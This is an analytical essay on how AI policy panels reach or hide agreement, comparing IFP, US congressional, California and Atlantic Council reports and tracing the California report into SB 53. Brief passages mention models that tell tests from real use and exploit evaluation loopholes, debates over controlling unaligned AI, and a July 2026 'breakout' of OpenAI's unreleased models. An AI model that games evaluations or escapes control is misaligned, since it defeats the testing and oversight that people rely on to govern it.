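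IFP's trigger is much vaguer. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, to write guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated AI research. In the report's summary, IFP promises incentives once a company crosses a threshold, but in the detailed recommendation it says only that a breach "would trigger consideration of efforts to reallocate resources". IFP adds that nobody needs to follow the guidelines exactly, and that it is not asking the government or companies to commit to any particular set.

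This caution is reasonable because nobody yet knows the right thresholds, and IFP sees the guidelines mainly as a way to make officials and companies plan for a sudden jump in capabilities. A sceptic could accept a planning exercise, but a worried colleague would be mistaken to think the guidelines provide an emergency brake.

A conditional recommendation has to specify what is measured, who measures it, what level triggers action, what the action is and when it must be taken. If any of these is missing, the panel's members have only postponed their argument. Even a trigger that sounds definite can be too vague. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 federal bill that IFP cites, would cover unreleased models that can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research, and a company and a regulator could easily disagree about what "materially" means.

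A precise trigger can also fail to activate when it should. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model might therefore score below the threshold in a test but behave more dangerously in real use.

### Measures that each camp wants for its own reasons

People do not need to agree about the future to support the same law. The subtitle of IFP's report promises "23 low-regret policy recommendations", meaning measures that would be worth having even if automated AI research never became dangerous. It sets five criteria for choosing them. Each measure should:

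1. target only AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious laboratories and countries;
5. avoid creating a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

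The criteria seem designed to answer objections that IFP expected. The second, for example, should reassure people who want AI's benefits quickly, and the fifth people who distrust regulators. IFP says that all 23 proposals meet the criteria but does not assess each proposal individually. Two of the proposals fare very differently when tested against the criteria.

Recommendation 14, on biological threats, would have Congress require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. It also includes an early-warning system for new pathogens at $80 million a year, stocks of respirators and medicines, and trials of technology that cleans indoor air. Recommendation 16 would close gaps in the controls on selling AI chips to China. It would stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through approved sales, smuggling or front companies, or from renting them through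 foreign cloud services.

| Criterion | Biological threats | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only dangerous AI development | Most of it doesn't touch AI development | Affects harmless uses of the chips too |
| Spreads existing AI | Little effect, apart from limits on some pathogen data | Slower in China, perhaps faster in the US and allied countries |
| Worthwhile if the risk is unlikely | Yes, because natural pandemics also happen | Yes for those who want a US lead over China, but chipmakers lose sales |
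| Doesn't punish caution | No obvious effect | Treats careful and careless Chinese developers alike |
| Hard to misuse | Mostly spending, plus screening rules | Uses an existing agency, but adds location checks on chips |

The biological proposal is low-regret in the ordinary sense, because a sceptic can ignore AI altogether and still support it as preparation for the next flu pandemic. IFP accepts that experts still disagree about whether AI helps novices make biological weapons, and that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025. The proposal's weak point is that the report doesn't estimate the cost of the stockpiles, the spare factory capacity or the incentives for building owners.

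Read literally, the chip proposal fails the first criterion, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a translation service. IFP argues that the US has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and could have well over a hundred times as much with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It says a bigger lead would let American companies spend more on safety without falling behind. That may be right, but it will persuade only people who already want the US to stay ahead. A member who thinks the race itself is the danger, or one who works for NVIDIA, could strongly regret the measure.

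IFP doesn't seem to have checked its proposals with people with different views. The acknowledgments thank only Mauricio Baker and Tom Milton for comments, without giving their affiliations, and there is no list of reviewers from chipmakers, AI companies or civil-liberties groups. IFP may have talked to many others informally, but its claim that people with different views could accept all 23 measures remains a prediction.

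A text that declared opponents have signed is better evidence. In April 2025 one group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts slower change, like that brought by electricity. The two sides seemed unlikely to work together. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why a middle ground is hard to find, and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims.

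Yet in November 2025 they published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with eleven points of agreement. It began with a two-day workshop in July, where Kapoor, Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* side and the researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini, who belonged to neither camp, then wrote a first draft from his conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it several times until they felt it represented their views. This probably helped, because neither side had to start from its opponents' wording.

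The two sides kept mostly to the next few years, where their forecasts overlap, and defined the terms that had caused confusion. Most usefully, they often printed each side's reasons beside the shared claim. For example, both want research on aligning AI, which means making it behave as people intend, and on controlling AI that isn't aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the safety to come from controls. *AI 2027* predicts that controls will fail once AI becomes far more capable than people, and so treats solving alignment as essential. Both sides could support a budget that paid for both kinds of research, but they might disagree if a legislature had to choose one.

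Some of the agreement was also fragile. Everyone expected that "strong AGI", defined as AI at least as capable as top humans at virtually everything, would probably not arrive before 2029. But the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely", since their middle estimates were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Agreement was also easier to reach than it would be on a commission, because the statement had six authors and no bill depended on it.

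### Calling for more evidence

Opponents can nearly always agree to call for more research, and both sides may need the results even if they want opposite laws. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is an agreement of this kind. Its priorities include secure facilities for testing models and better ways to assess loss of control.

Calling for more evidence becomes evasive when it replaces a decision. IFP wants AI companies to publish much more about how far they have automated their research, including how often people review the AI's work, and notes that they now disclose most of this only in a limited way or not at all. Yet it recommends against requiring disclosure by law, and instead suggests that employees encourage their managers to share more. Companies will find this easy to accept. But companies with the most worrying figures have the least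 reason to volunteer them, so the published evidence could make automation look safer than it is.

The United Nations panel lists questions that science can't yet answer with confidence, such as whether AI's effects on single tasks will add up to growth across whole economies, and how much AI increases the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. Listing them is honest and could guide research funding. A policy panel should also say what it would recommend for each plausible answer, and what governments should do if no answer comes by a certain date. Otherwise, opponents of regulation can cite the gap as a reason to wait and supporters as a reason for caution.

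### Recording dissent

Members who can't agree on a sentence can record their disagreement in the report. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of Bengio's reports, has a section called "Differing views". The organisers showed a nearly final draft to the government-nominated advisers, tried to reach consensus, and offered to note any remaining disagreement.

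Ireland's adviser, Ciarán Seoighe, recorded his disagreement twice. He thought the report's tone was too negative and could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken its influence on policymakers. He also wanted future editions to cover AI's effects on education and democracy, and called the lack of material on human-rights assessments a significant omission. His notes take up less than a page, but readers can see from them who disagreed and what he wanted instead. The contents list of the second full edition has no section for such notes.

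Many groups use a general disclaimer instead. The United Nations panel writes that no member has to endorse every point, and that the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably they meant "unanimous"). A Carnegie Endowment paper on international assessments of AI (2024) similarly warns that its many authors may not agree with everything in it. Bengio and colleagues go further, stating that their report does not necessarily represent the views of anyone who wrote it, even the chair, who has ultimate responsibility for it.

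Such disclaimers make it easy to join, especially for people whose employers might complain. But readers can't tell from them whether a member disliked one adjective or rejected a whole chapter. Members have more to lose by signing a dissent, so a dissent is better evidence of a serious objection.

Dissent can also weaken a report. A company with one seat could use a sharply worded dissent to suggest that the panel was evenly split, and a long series of minor complaints would bury the important ones. The convener can limit this by asking dissenters to name the passage, give their reasons and supply wording they would have accepted, and by printing how many members joined them. Members need to know from the start that they can dissent. If they learn this only when the text is final, they have little time to write a dissent, and their colleagues have no chance to address the objection.

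### A test for empty agreement

A panel can catch many hollow recommendations by asking whether two members who want opposite laws could both cite the same sentence in support. The table applies this test to five examples.

| Recommendation | Supporter of strict rules | Opponent of new rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine binding law with voluntary measures (United Nations) | Cites the binding law | Cites the voluntary measures | Empty |
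| Write risk guidelines that nobody has to follow to the letter (IFP) | Cites it as a first step towards law | Cites it as a substitute for law | Mostly empty |
| Require frontier developers to be transparent about their safety measures (Asterisk) | Cites it for detailed reports | Can't cite it against any law, but can for a very weak one | Partly real |
| Give CAISI at least $84 million a year (IFP) | Cites it | Can't cite it to keep CAISI small | Real |
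| Don't force companies to publish data on research automation (IFP) | Can't cite it | Cites it | Real |

Agreement on a recommendation is empty when panel members accept the same sentence but expect different laws from it. This test applies only to recommendations, because both sides should be able to cite a good finding, such as how often a model fails a safety test. Members can also support a measure for different reasons. If one wants an early-warning system for pathogens because of AI and another because of flu, they still want Congress to pass the same law.

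Before publishing, a panel can check whether its members agree on what a recommendation means by asking one member from each side to write, separately, the legal clause they think it supports. For "developers should be transparent about safety", one might write a duty to publish every test result and the other a duty to post a one-page policy. If the clauses differ like this, the drafter has to add detail to the recommendation until someone objects, then find out whether the panel still agrees. If it doesn't, the report should print both clauses with the names of the members who support each.

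## What the finished reports recommend and leave out

Four American reports published between May 2024 and June 2026 overlap enough to compare proposal by proposal. The earliest is *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the four senators of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote after nine forums with more than 150 experts. The others are the House task force's report, which has 66 findings and 89 recommendations, the California report, and the Atlantic Council report.

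In the table, "recommended" means the authors want a government to do something. "Discussed" means they raise an idea without taking a position on it, or only ask someone to look into it. The House column is based on published summaries and reactions, so "none found" is weaker evidence of an omission than "absent".

| Proposal | Senate roadmap, May 2024 | House task force, December 2024 | California, June 2025 | Atlantic Council, June 2026 |
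|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Recommended: "at least $32 billion per year" | Recommended | Absent from the eight principles | Recommended: $32 billion is "a worthy goal" |
| Government testing capacity | Recommended | Recommended | Discussed: could use federal expertise | Recommended |
| Transparency requirements | Discussed: "consider developing legislation" | Discussed: no general duty on developers | Recommended: "requirements on industry to publish information" | Recommended: "mandatory and voluntary standards" |
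| Incident reporting | Discussed: "explore whether there is a need" for an information-sharing centre | None found | Recommended | Recommended, in the same sentence as transparency |
| Whistleblower protection | Absent | None found | Recommended | Absent |
| Third-party evaluation | Discussed: auditing standards, but no duty | Discussed: testing led by industry | Recommended: "safe harbors for third-party evaluators" | Discussed: "independent assurance mechanisms" build trust |
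| Liability | Discussed: "consider whether there is a need" | Recommended for healthcare only | Discussed: insurance, in passing | Absent |
| Licensing | Absent | None found | Absent from the eight principles | Absent |
| Pre-emption | Absent | Discussed in its own chapter | Discussed: federal action with "comparable" protection | Discussed: warns against "poorly designed" pre-emption |

None of the four groups in the table recommended a general liability rule, a licence for frontier models or a position on pre-emption. People often say that mixed panels avoid these subjects and settle on information and spending, and the table supports the first part of that claim.

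Of the four reports, only the Atlantic Council commission's recommended both some spending and some measures that would produce information about AI companies. The reports from the two groups in Congress recommended spending but no general duty to disclose information. The California report recommended all four of the information measures but no research budget.

### Research money and government tests

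The senators wanted Congress to raise non-defence AI spending to $32 billion a year "as soon as possible", with emergency funding to fill the gap until then. Two years later the Atlantic Council endorsed the same figure. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would be, because both groups took the number from an earlier federal body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Todd Young also had a role in both groups, as one of the four senators and later as an honorary co-chair of the Atlantic Council's commission.

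Federal funding for AI research has stayed at about $3.3 billion a year for four years, according to the Atlantic Council, so the target is nearly ten times current spending. The Council would double the budget every year, reaching the target in the fourth year. Neither group proposed a tax or a cut elsewhere to pay for it, and leaving that out makes a target much easier to agree on.

Such agreement does not always bring the recommended funding. The senators wanted Congress to authorise and fund the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power and data, and the Atlantic Council wants the same. A task force that Congress set up had recommended $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year, but the programme receives about $30 million a year.

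Support for government testing is also broad. The senators asked for money for testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including its AI Safety Institute, and for NIST's backlog of building repairs. The Atlantic Council wants the government to fund research on how to evaluate models, and notes that NIST's CAISI has carried out more than forty evaluations of frontier models. Neither group specified how much to spend on testing.

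The House task force also supported investment in evaluations, but some of its admirers liked it for limiting the government's role. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technologies, praised its call for industry-led testing methods. His comment is one of fifteen responses collected in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). A government-run laboratory and a standard written by companies can both count as "testing capacity", so the reports may agree less in this row than they appear to.

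### What companies would have to disclose

The Californian proposals are the most specific. Bommasani and colleagues name four areas where the public knows too little: how developers acquire data, how they keep models safe and secure, how they test them before release, and what effects the models have once released. Protection for whistleblowers and outside testers would help people check what the companies publish. The authors also expect existing regulators to handle some of the problems that incident reports reveal, which should make reporting more acceptable to people who oppose a new AI agency.

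The Atlantic Council's entries are much more debatable. Its commission listed transparency and incident reporting among five subjects for federal standards, along with risk tiers, procurement and data governance. It didn't specify which standards should be mandatory, what a developer would have to publish or what counts as an incident. A company that expects voluntary transparency standards and a campaigner who expects a law could both support that wording. A stricter reading would change both entries to "discussed" and leave California's group as the only one that recommended any of the four information measures.

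The commission was more definite about information that companies would probably be glad to share. It proposed a centre where AI companies and the government would exchange warnings about threats to the AI supply chain, which the senators had only wanted committees to explore. It also proposed a national scorecard of US progress in AI, covering areas from public trust to electricity supply.

The scorecard would measure the country more than the AI companies. In its section on governance, the commission calls the speed at which government adopts AI "one of the clearest indicators" of the capacity to govern it. Slow procurement is a problem for agencies that want to use good software, but a government could do well on that indicator by buying AI quickly, even if no developer published a safety test.

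Readers of the House report disagreed about whether it asked for transparency. Access Now, a digital rights group, welcomed its recommendations for "boosting transparency". Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, criticised it for failing to call for transparency requirements. The two groups may have had different duties in mind, such as telling people that software rejected their loan application and publishing the results of safety tests.

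### Liability, licensing and pre-emption

The senators devoted one of their nine forums to privacy and liability, so they can't have overlooked liability. They wrote that AI's rapid development and varying degrees of autonomy make it hard to decide who is legally responsible for harm. They then asked committees to consider whether developers, the businesses that deploy AI or its users need new or clearer standards, a request general enough to have been written before the forum.

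The House task force went further in one industry, healthcare, where it recommended supporting liability standards for AI. Liability is more manageable there than for a general-purpose model, because medicine already has rules on malpractice and defective devices. California's group mentioned insurance incentives, and one of its reviewers later complained publicly that it had ignored liability. The Atlantic Council's commission warned that a serious safety failure could set the industry back by years, but didn't discuss who should pay the people harmed.

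None of the reports recommended a licensing law, which would require a developer to get the government's permission before training or releasing a model. The senators came closest by asking committees to work out what circumstances would justify compulsory evaluation before release. They also encouraged companies not to release systems that fail to meet industry standards, which leaves the decision with the companies.

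In the chapter on national security, though, the same four senators suggested much stronger controls. They asked committees to develop a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. They based the idea on how the Department of Energy treats Restricted Data, the legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons. Classification could restrict a developer more than a licence would. The senators asked only for a framework, but they were evidently willing to consider drastic government powers when the stated danger was a foreign enemy.

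The Senate roadmap does not cover pre-emption. The senators supported a strong federal privacy law without saying whether it should override state privacy laws, even though that question had already held up privacy bills for years. The House task force gave pre-emption a chapter and recommended a study of existing AI regulations.

The two later groups each described both sides of the pre-emption problem. Bommasani and colleagues want states to align their rules, but they also write that states have a fundamental obligation to keep their citizens safe. They would leave room for federal action that protects consumers to a comparable degree, which is close to a condition for accepting pre-emption. A member of Congress could cite the Atlantic Council's chapter for or against almost any pre-emption bill, because it supports a federal framework to reduce reliance on differing state laws but warns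 that a badly designed one could remove protections for civil rights and public safety.

### Where the panels did take sides

Such groups do sometimes support binding rules. The senators supported a privacy law that would cover how much data companies collect, how they secure it and what rights consumers have. They also asked committees to develop legislation against online child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images. Few politicians would oppose such legislation, and the harm is beyond dispute.

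The Atlantic Council's commission also took controversial positions. It criticised the Trump administration's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners, and proposed raising the cap on the number of these visas. It wanted a successor to the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyber incidents until it was dissolved.

Technology companies hire many people on H-1B visas, so a commission with thirteen members from such companies could probably agree on that recommendation easily. But the commission also recommended that data centres pay the full cost of electricity infrastructure built solely to serve them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all operate data centres, had employees on the commission. They had reason to accept the expense, since the commission expected rising electricity bills to turn the public against AI. Even so, the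 recommendation is evidence that company employees won't block every proposal that costs their employers money.

### Why they leave the same things out

Disagreement among members is the obvious explanation for the gaps, but the four groups also had different instructions, dates and political circumstances.

The mandate explains much of the difference between California and the others. Newsom asked for help with guardrails, and a state is unlikely to provide $32 billion for research. In Congress, respect for committees can't explain why the senators were firm about money and tentative about liability. They presented their roadmap as a complement to committees' work, which could account for all the requests to "consider" and "explore". But the Appropriations Committee has its own jurisdiction too, and the senators gave it a funding target.

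The earlier and later reports differ most on incident reporting and pre-emption. Both reports from 2024 are weak on incident reporting, but both later ones recommend it. Pre-emption is missing from the May 2024 roadmap but appears in the three reports that followed. State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills during 2024, which made the question more pressing. However, the Atlantic Council's commission left out whistleblower protection, which California's group had recommended a year earlier, in 2025.

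Politics probably affected the House report, but the change of president can't be the main reason for its caution about liability. The task force delivered the report a month before President Trump took office, and an analysis in Lawfare noted that he had chosen David Sacks, who had long argued for less regulation, to oversee AI policy. Members who wanted the next Congress to use their work had good reason not to propose new duties. But the Senate roadmap came out earlier, under President Biden. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reported that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, led that effort and that the roadmap was just as cautious about liability.

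The state of the evidence is a good explanation for why the reports leave out licensing. A regulator needs a reliable test before it can refuse a licence, and Bommasani and colleagues describe current tests as "nascent and ad hoc". People who favour licensing in principle might therefore agree that it is too early. The same argument works less well for liability, because courts can assess harm after it happens without predicting what a model will do. It hardly works at all for pre-emption, because no experiment will show whether California or Congress should make the rules.

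Pre-emption is therefore the strongest evidence that disagreement kept recommendations out of the reports. Three groups raised it and understood the main arguments, but none chose a side. The texts don't show whether disagreement explains the omissions on liability and licensing. A panel would leave out licensing if its members were deadlocked over it, but also if they all thought it was a bad idea.

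A group of people with similar views can at least show that a clear position was possible. In November 2025 the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, warned in the title of a report that overriding state AI laws carries "serious risks". The report appeared between the California and Atlantic Council reports, when House Republican leaders were considering adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill. That summer, Congress had considered a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The think tank points out that it would have blocked most AI laws in any state it applied to.

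The Atlantic Council's commission mentioned some of the same dangers seven months later but drew no conclusion from them. The comparison is imperfect, because a think tank that publishes a report on a single question will nearly always answer it, while the commission had six large subjects to cover. Even so, the commission can't be excused on the grounds that nobody knew enough about pre-emption to have an opinion.

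### Too vague, or sensibly restrained?

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the Senate roadmap's 31 pages (*U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*). In *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate*, the Bipartisan Policy Center instead praised the senators for carefully balancing AI's possible benefits and harms.

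The senators' roadmap pleased business. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations and found that many matched ones the Chamber had long supported. This overlap is weak evidence that companies got what they wanted, because the Chamber's first example was the National AI Research Resource, whose main users would be academics, and the senators also wrote that existing laws on consumer protection and civil rights must apply effectively to AI. A better reason for suspicion is that the senators firmly backed the spending business wanted but were tentative about most of the duties it would have to bear.

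The House report drew similar complaints. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said it was "gesturing towards the many material harms" of AI while offering few meaningful recommendations to address them. She thought it strongly favoured faster adoption, even in areas where the benefits of large AI systems were unproven. But Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, found it clear about what to regulate, who should do it and how. He valued its focus on problems new to AI that existing laws don't cover.

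That focus was deliberate, as the law firm Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* lists identifying whether an AI issue is really new among the task force's guiding principles. This is a sensible way to avoid duplicate laws. Brennan would reply that the restraint was one-sided, because Congress was helping AI spread while it waited to regulate it. She pointed out that a defence bill with provisions to speed up military use of AI had passed both chambers that same week. Alex Ault of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law similarly warned Congress not to "sign blank checks" for AI development while its adoption harmed communities of colour.

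The task force preferred to let each industry's regulator deal with harms as they appeared. Common Sense Media objected that companies should build safety into their products from the start. It compared the task force's approach to Congress's handling of social media, where waiting had left users unprotected. Chilson defended the gradual approach as a good fit for a technology that has so many uses and changes so quickly. He particularly liked that it put demonstrable harms ahead of speculative risks.

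Chilson had the better argument about ordinary software, which a regulator can judge by its results in a bank or a hospital. For the most capable models, his distinction has become less useful to opponents of regulation. When the task force wrote its report, many people would have called an event like the July 2026 breakout of OpenAI's unreleased models speculative. A legislator could now cite that breakout as a demonstrable harm to argue for new rules.

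Some critics thought the report was weak on the power of large companies. Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty was surprised that the task force had left competition policy to an appendix. She also attacked its caution on copyright. The task force had repeated the companies' argument that protecting copyrighted training data could be very hard at scale, and she replied that calculating the nutritional content of food is also hard, but the law still requires it. In the task force's defence, courts were already considering whether AI companies could train on copyrighted work without permission, and Congress often waits for such rulings. Radsch thought the delay would let an industry grow around what she called theft.

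Even people with similar politics read the House report's discussion of pre-emption differently. Castro thought it highlighted the benefits of replacing a patchwork of state laws with one national framework. He and a colleague had also complained about that patchwork in *House AI Report Lays the Foundation for a Clear, Credible U.S. Vision* (Omaar and Castro, 2024). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also favours light regulation, liked the report's flexible approach but said that it "completely punts" on state laws.

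Thierer was right that the task force hadn't answered the question, but answering it would have lost the task force support from one side or the other. Common Sense Media also disliked inconsistent laws, but it wanted a strong federal minimum that states could add to. That would allow more of the state and local rules whose spread worried Thierer.

The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) noted how similar the House report was to the Senate's. Alondra Nelson, a fellow at the Center for American Progress, was encouraged by the House members' search for common ground on privacy, worker protection and discrimination, but said Congress should have done much more over the preceding year to turn consensus into legislation.

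## From the California report to California law

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, on 29 September 2025, fifteen weeks after his experts published their final report. According to *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, SB 53 enacts the experts' recommendations. The Economic Security Project, one of the bill's sponsors, gives the same account in *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025). Newsom had requested the report himself, and both Wiener's office and the Project had campaigned for him to sign the bill, so they had good reason to stress the connection. Recommendation tracing can check such claims without relying on the people who make them.

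### How recommendation tracing works

The method compares dated documents, most of which are public.

1. Split the report into separate recommendations and note when each one first became public, which may have been in a draft.
2. Collect every dated version of the bill, along with earlier bills on the same subject.
3. For each recommendation, find the first version of the bill that has a matching clause.
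4. Compare the wording. Many people want to protect whistleblowers, so a clause that does so is weak evidence of influence. An unusual detail that appears in both texts is much stronger.
5. Follow the clause to the signed law and note what legislators changed on the way.

If a clause was in the bill before the draft report was published, it can't have come from the report, although a panel member could have suggested it privately. If the clause was added afterwards, it may have come from the report, or from a company, a campaign group or an older bill.

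### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Wiener had already written a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, a developer would have needed safeguards against cyberattacks, the ability to shut the model down completely, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm before training such a model. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable such harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable.

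Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors. A new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers planned to train a covered model. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. The bill also included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

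Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was high-risk. He added that it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that safety protocols "must be adopted".

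*California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published by the San Francisco Public Press, reports that the veto followed intense pressure from 165 opponents on the industry's side. So even before the panel met, Newsom could be seen as wanting either better evidence or a bill that companies would tolerate.

### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

The dates of the votes and amendments come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a record of the bill's progress.

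| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January | Wiener introduces SB 53 as a single sentence of intent |
| 27 February | He replaces it with whistleblower protection and CalCompute |
| 18 March | Newsom's experts publish their draft report |
| 28 May | The Senate passes the bill, 37–0 |
| 17 June | The experts publish their final report |
| 8 July | Wiener adds safety protocols, reports on each model and incident reporting |
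| 17 July | The Assembly adds audits from 2030 and a revenue threshold |
| 2 and 5 September | The Assembly removes the audits and narrows several other clauses |
| 12 and 13 September | The Assembly passes the bill, 59–7, and the Senate accepts the changes, 29–8 |
| 29 September | Newsom signs it |

The January sentence still appears, as deleted text, in the version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) filed on 27 February. That sentence announced safeguards that might include "the findings" of Newsom's working group. Wiener had therefore linked his bill to the report ten weeks before the public could read even a draft.

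The two parts of the February version clearly came before the draft. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, has a copy of the text collected on 5 March. The bill still had only those two parts three weeks after the draft came out, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), a hearing analysis dated 8 April.

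The Assembly later added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists them among the changes made since the Senate's vote in May, and the Assembly first amended the bill on 8 July, three weeks after the final report.

No senator voted against the bill in May, when it imposed few duties on companies, but eight did in September, when it imposed more.

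### Matching the recommendations to the law

The table compares the report with the signed text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Section numbers beginning with 22757 refer to the state's Business and Professions Code.

| Recommendation in the report | Clause in the signed law | In SB 1047? | When it entered SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make developers publish how they assess and reduce risks | Safety frameworks, 22757.12(a), and reports on each model, 22757.12(c) | Yes, with binding safety duties | After the final report |
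| Set up incident reporting, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | 22757.13 | Yes, for developers | After the final report |
| Protect whistleblowers | Labor Code 1107.1, for some employees | Yes | Before the March draft |
| Encourage third-party evaluation | No audits, but companies must describe their use of outside evaluators, 22757.12(a)(5) | Yes, with compulsory audits | After the final report |
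| Keep thresholds up to date | Yearly advice to the legislature, 22757.14 | Yes, through regulations | After the final report |
| None | CalCompute, Government Code 11546.8 | Yes | Before the March draft |

None of these clauses entered the bill between the draft and the final report. Wiener may have been waiting for the final text, as the January sentence implied he would. Four of the six rows therefore fit the claim that the report shaped the bill. But the third column weakens that claim, because Wiener's SB 1047 had already dealt with every subject in the table, including audits and incident reports.

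Bommasani and colleagues had proposed judging a threshold by how early a developer can tell whether it applies, how easily it can be measured, and whether outsiders can verify it. The law directs the state's Department of Technology to consider nearly the same three points when it recommends new definitions: how early developers can know whether they are covered, how complex the question is, and whether other parties can check the answer. Few people would arrive at these criteria independently, so the match is the best textual evidence that someone drafted part of the bill with the report at hand.

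The incident-reporting clause also matches the report, which recommended combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. The law lets any member of the public report an incident. This match is less distinctive because other industries already combine compulsory and voluntary reporting.

CalCompute did not come from the report, which has no principle about public computing. But Fei-Fei Li, one of the report's three leaders, may have helped the idea outside the panel. In its April analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee supported the project by citing a March 2024 newspaper article in which she warned that the public sector was falling far behind industry in resources and talent.

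### Clauses that the report did not support

Legislators sometimes credited the report with ideas that it opposed. SB 53 initially used only computing power to decide which developers it covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, quoted the report's criticism of that approach. In response, Wiener agreed to cover only companies with annual revenue above $100 million, a figure that Anthropic had used in a proposal nine days earlier. The threshold had risen to $500 million by September. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis of the 2 September version, lists the revenue threshold among "additional recommendations from the Working Group Report".

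But Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against thresholds based on the size of a company. They pointed out that small developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted this passage to legislators in September. The revenue threshold seems to have come from Anthropic's proposal and a wish to spare start-ups. It is the clearest case of the law departing from the report while citing it as support.

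The trade groups also stretched the report's meaning. They objected to requiring developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, and quoted the report's warning about disclosing specific vulnerabilities. That warning was about public disclosure, but the summaries were confidential.

The sponsors' matching of recommendations to clauses was also out of date by the final vote. In a letter that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reprinted in September, they said section 22757.12(c)(3) was based on the report's call for developers to justify their safety decisions. In the July text, that clause required developers to explain their reasons for releasing a model. The signed law drops this requirement and uses the same number for a clause that lets developers publish the required information inside a larger document.

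### What legislators weakened or dropped

Audits were the biggest loss between the report and the law. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called them a key element of the report that the bill still lacked, and compared self-assessment by developers to students grading their own exams. The committee also quoted the report's summary of public feedback, in which commenters had complained that the auditing industry was immature, and therefore gave auditors until 2030 to prepare. A few people who answered California's online form had thus helped set a date in the bill. Six weeks later, the floor analysis of the 2 September version no longer mentioned a duty to commission audits.

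Under the signed law, a large developer has to describe its approach to using outside evaluators and summarise how far they were involved in assessing each new model. It can comply by saying they were not involved. The report had recommended a safe harbour for independent researchers who test models, but the law does not include one.

The February bill's whistleblower protections covered contractors, unpaid advisers and company officers as well as ordinary employees. The panel then added material on contractors to its final report, but in September legislators removed contractors from the bill and limited the new protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had worried about bad publicity and trade secrets if too many people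 qualified.

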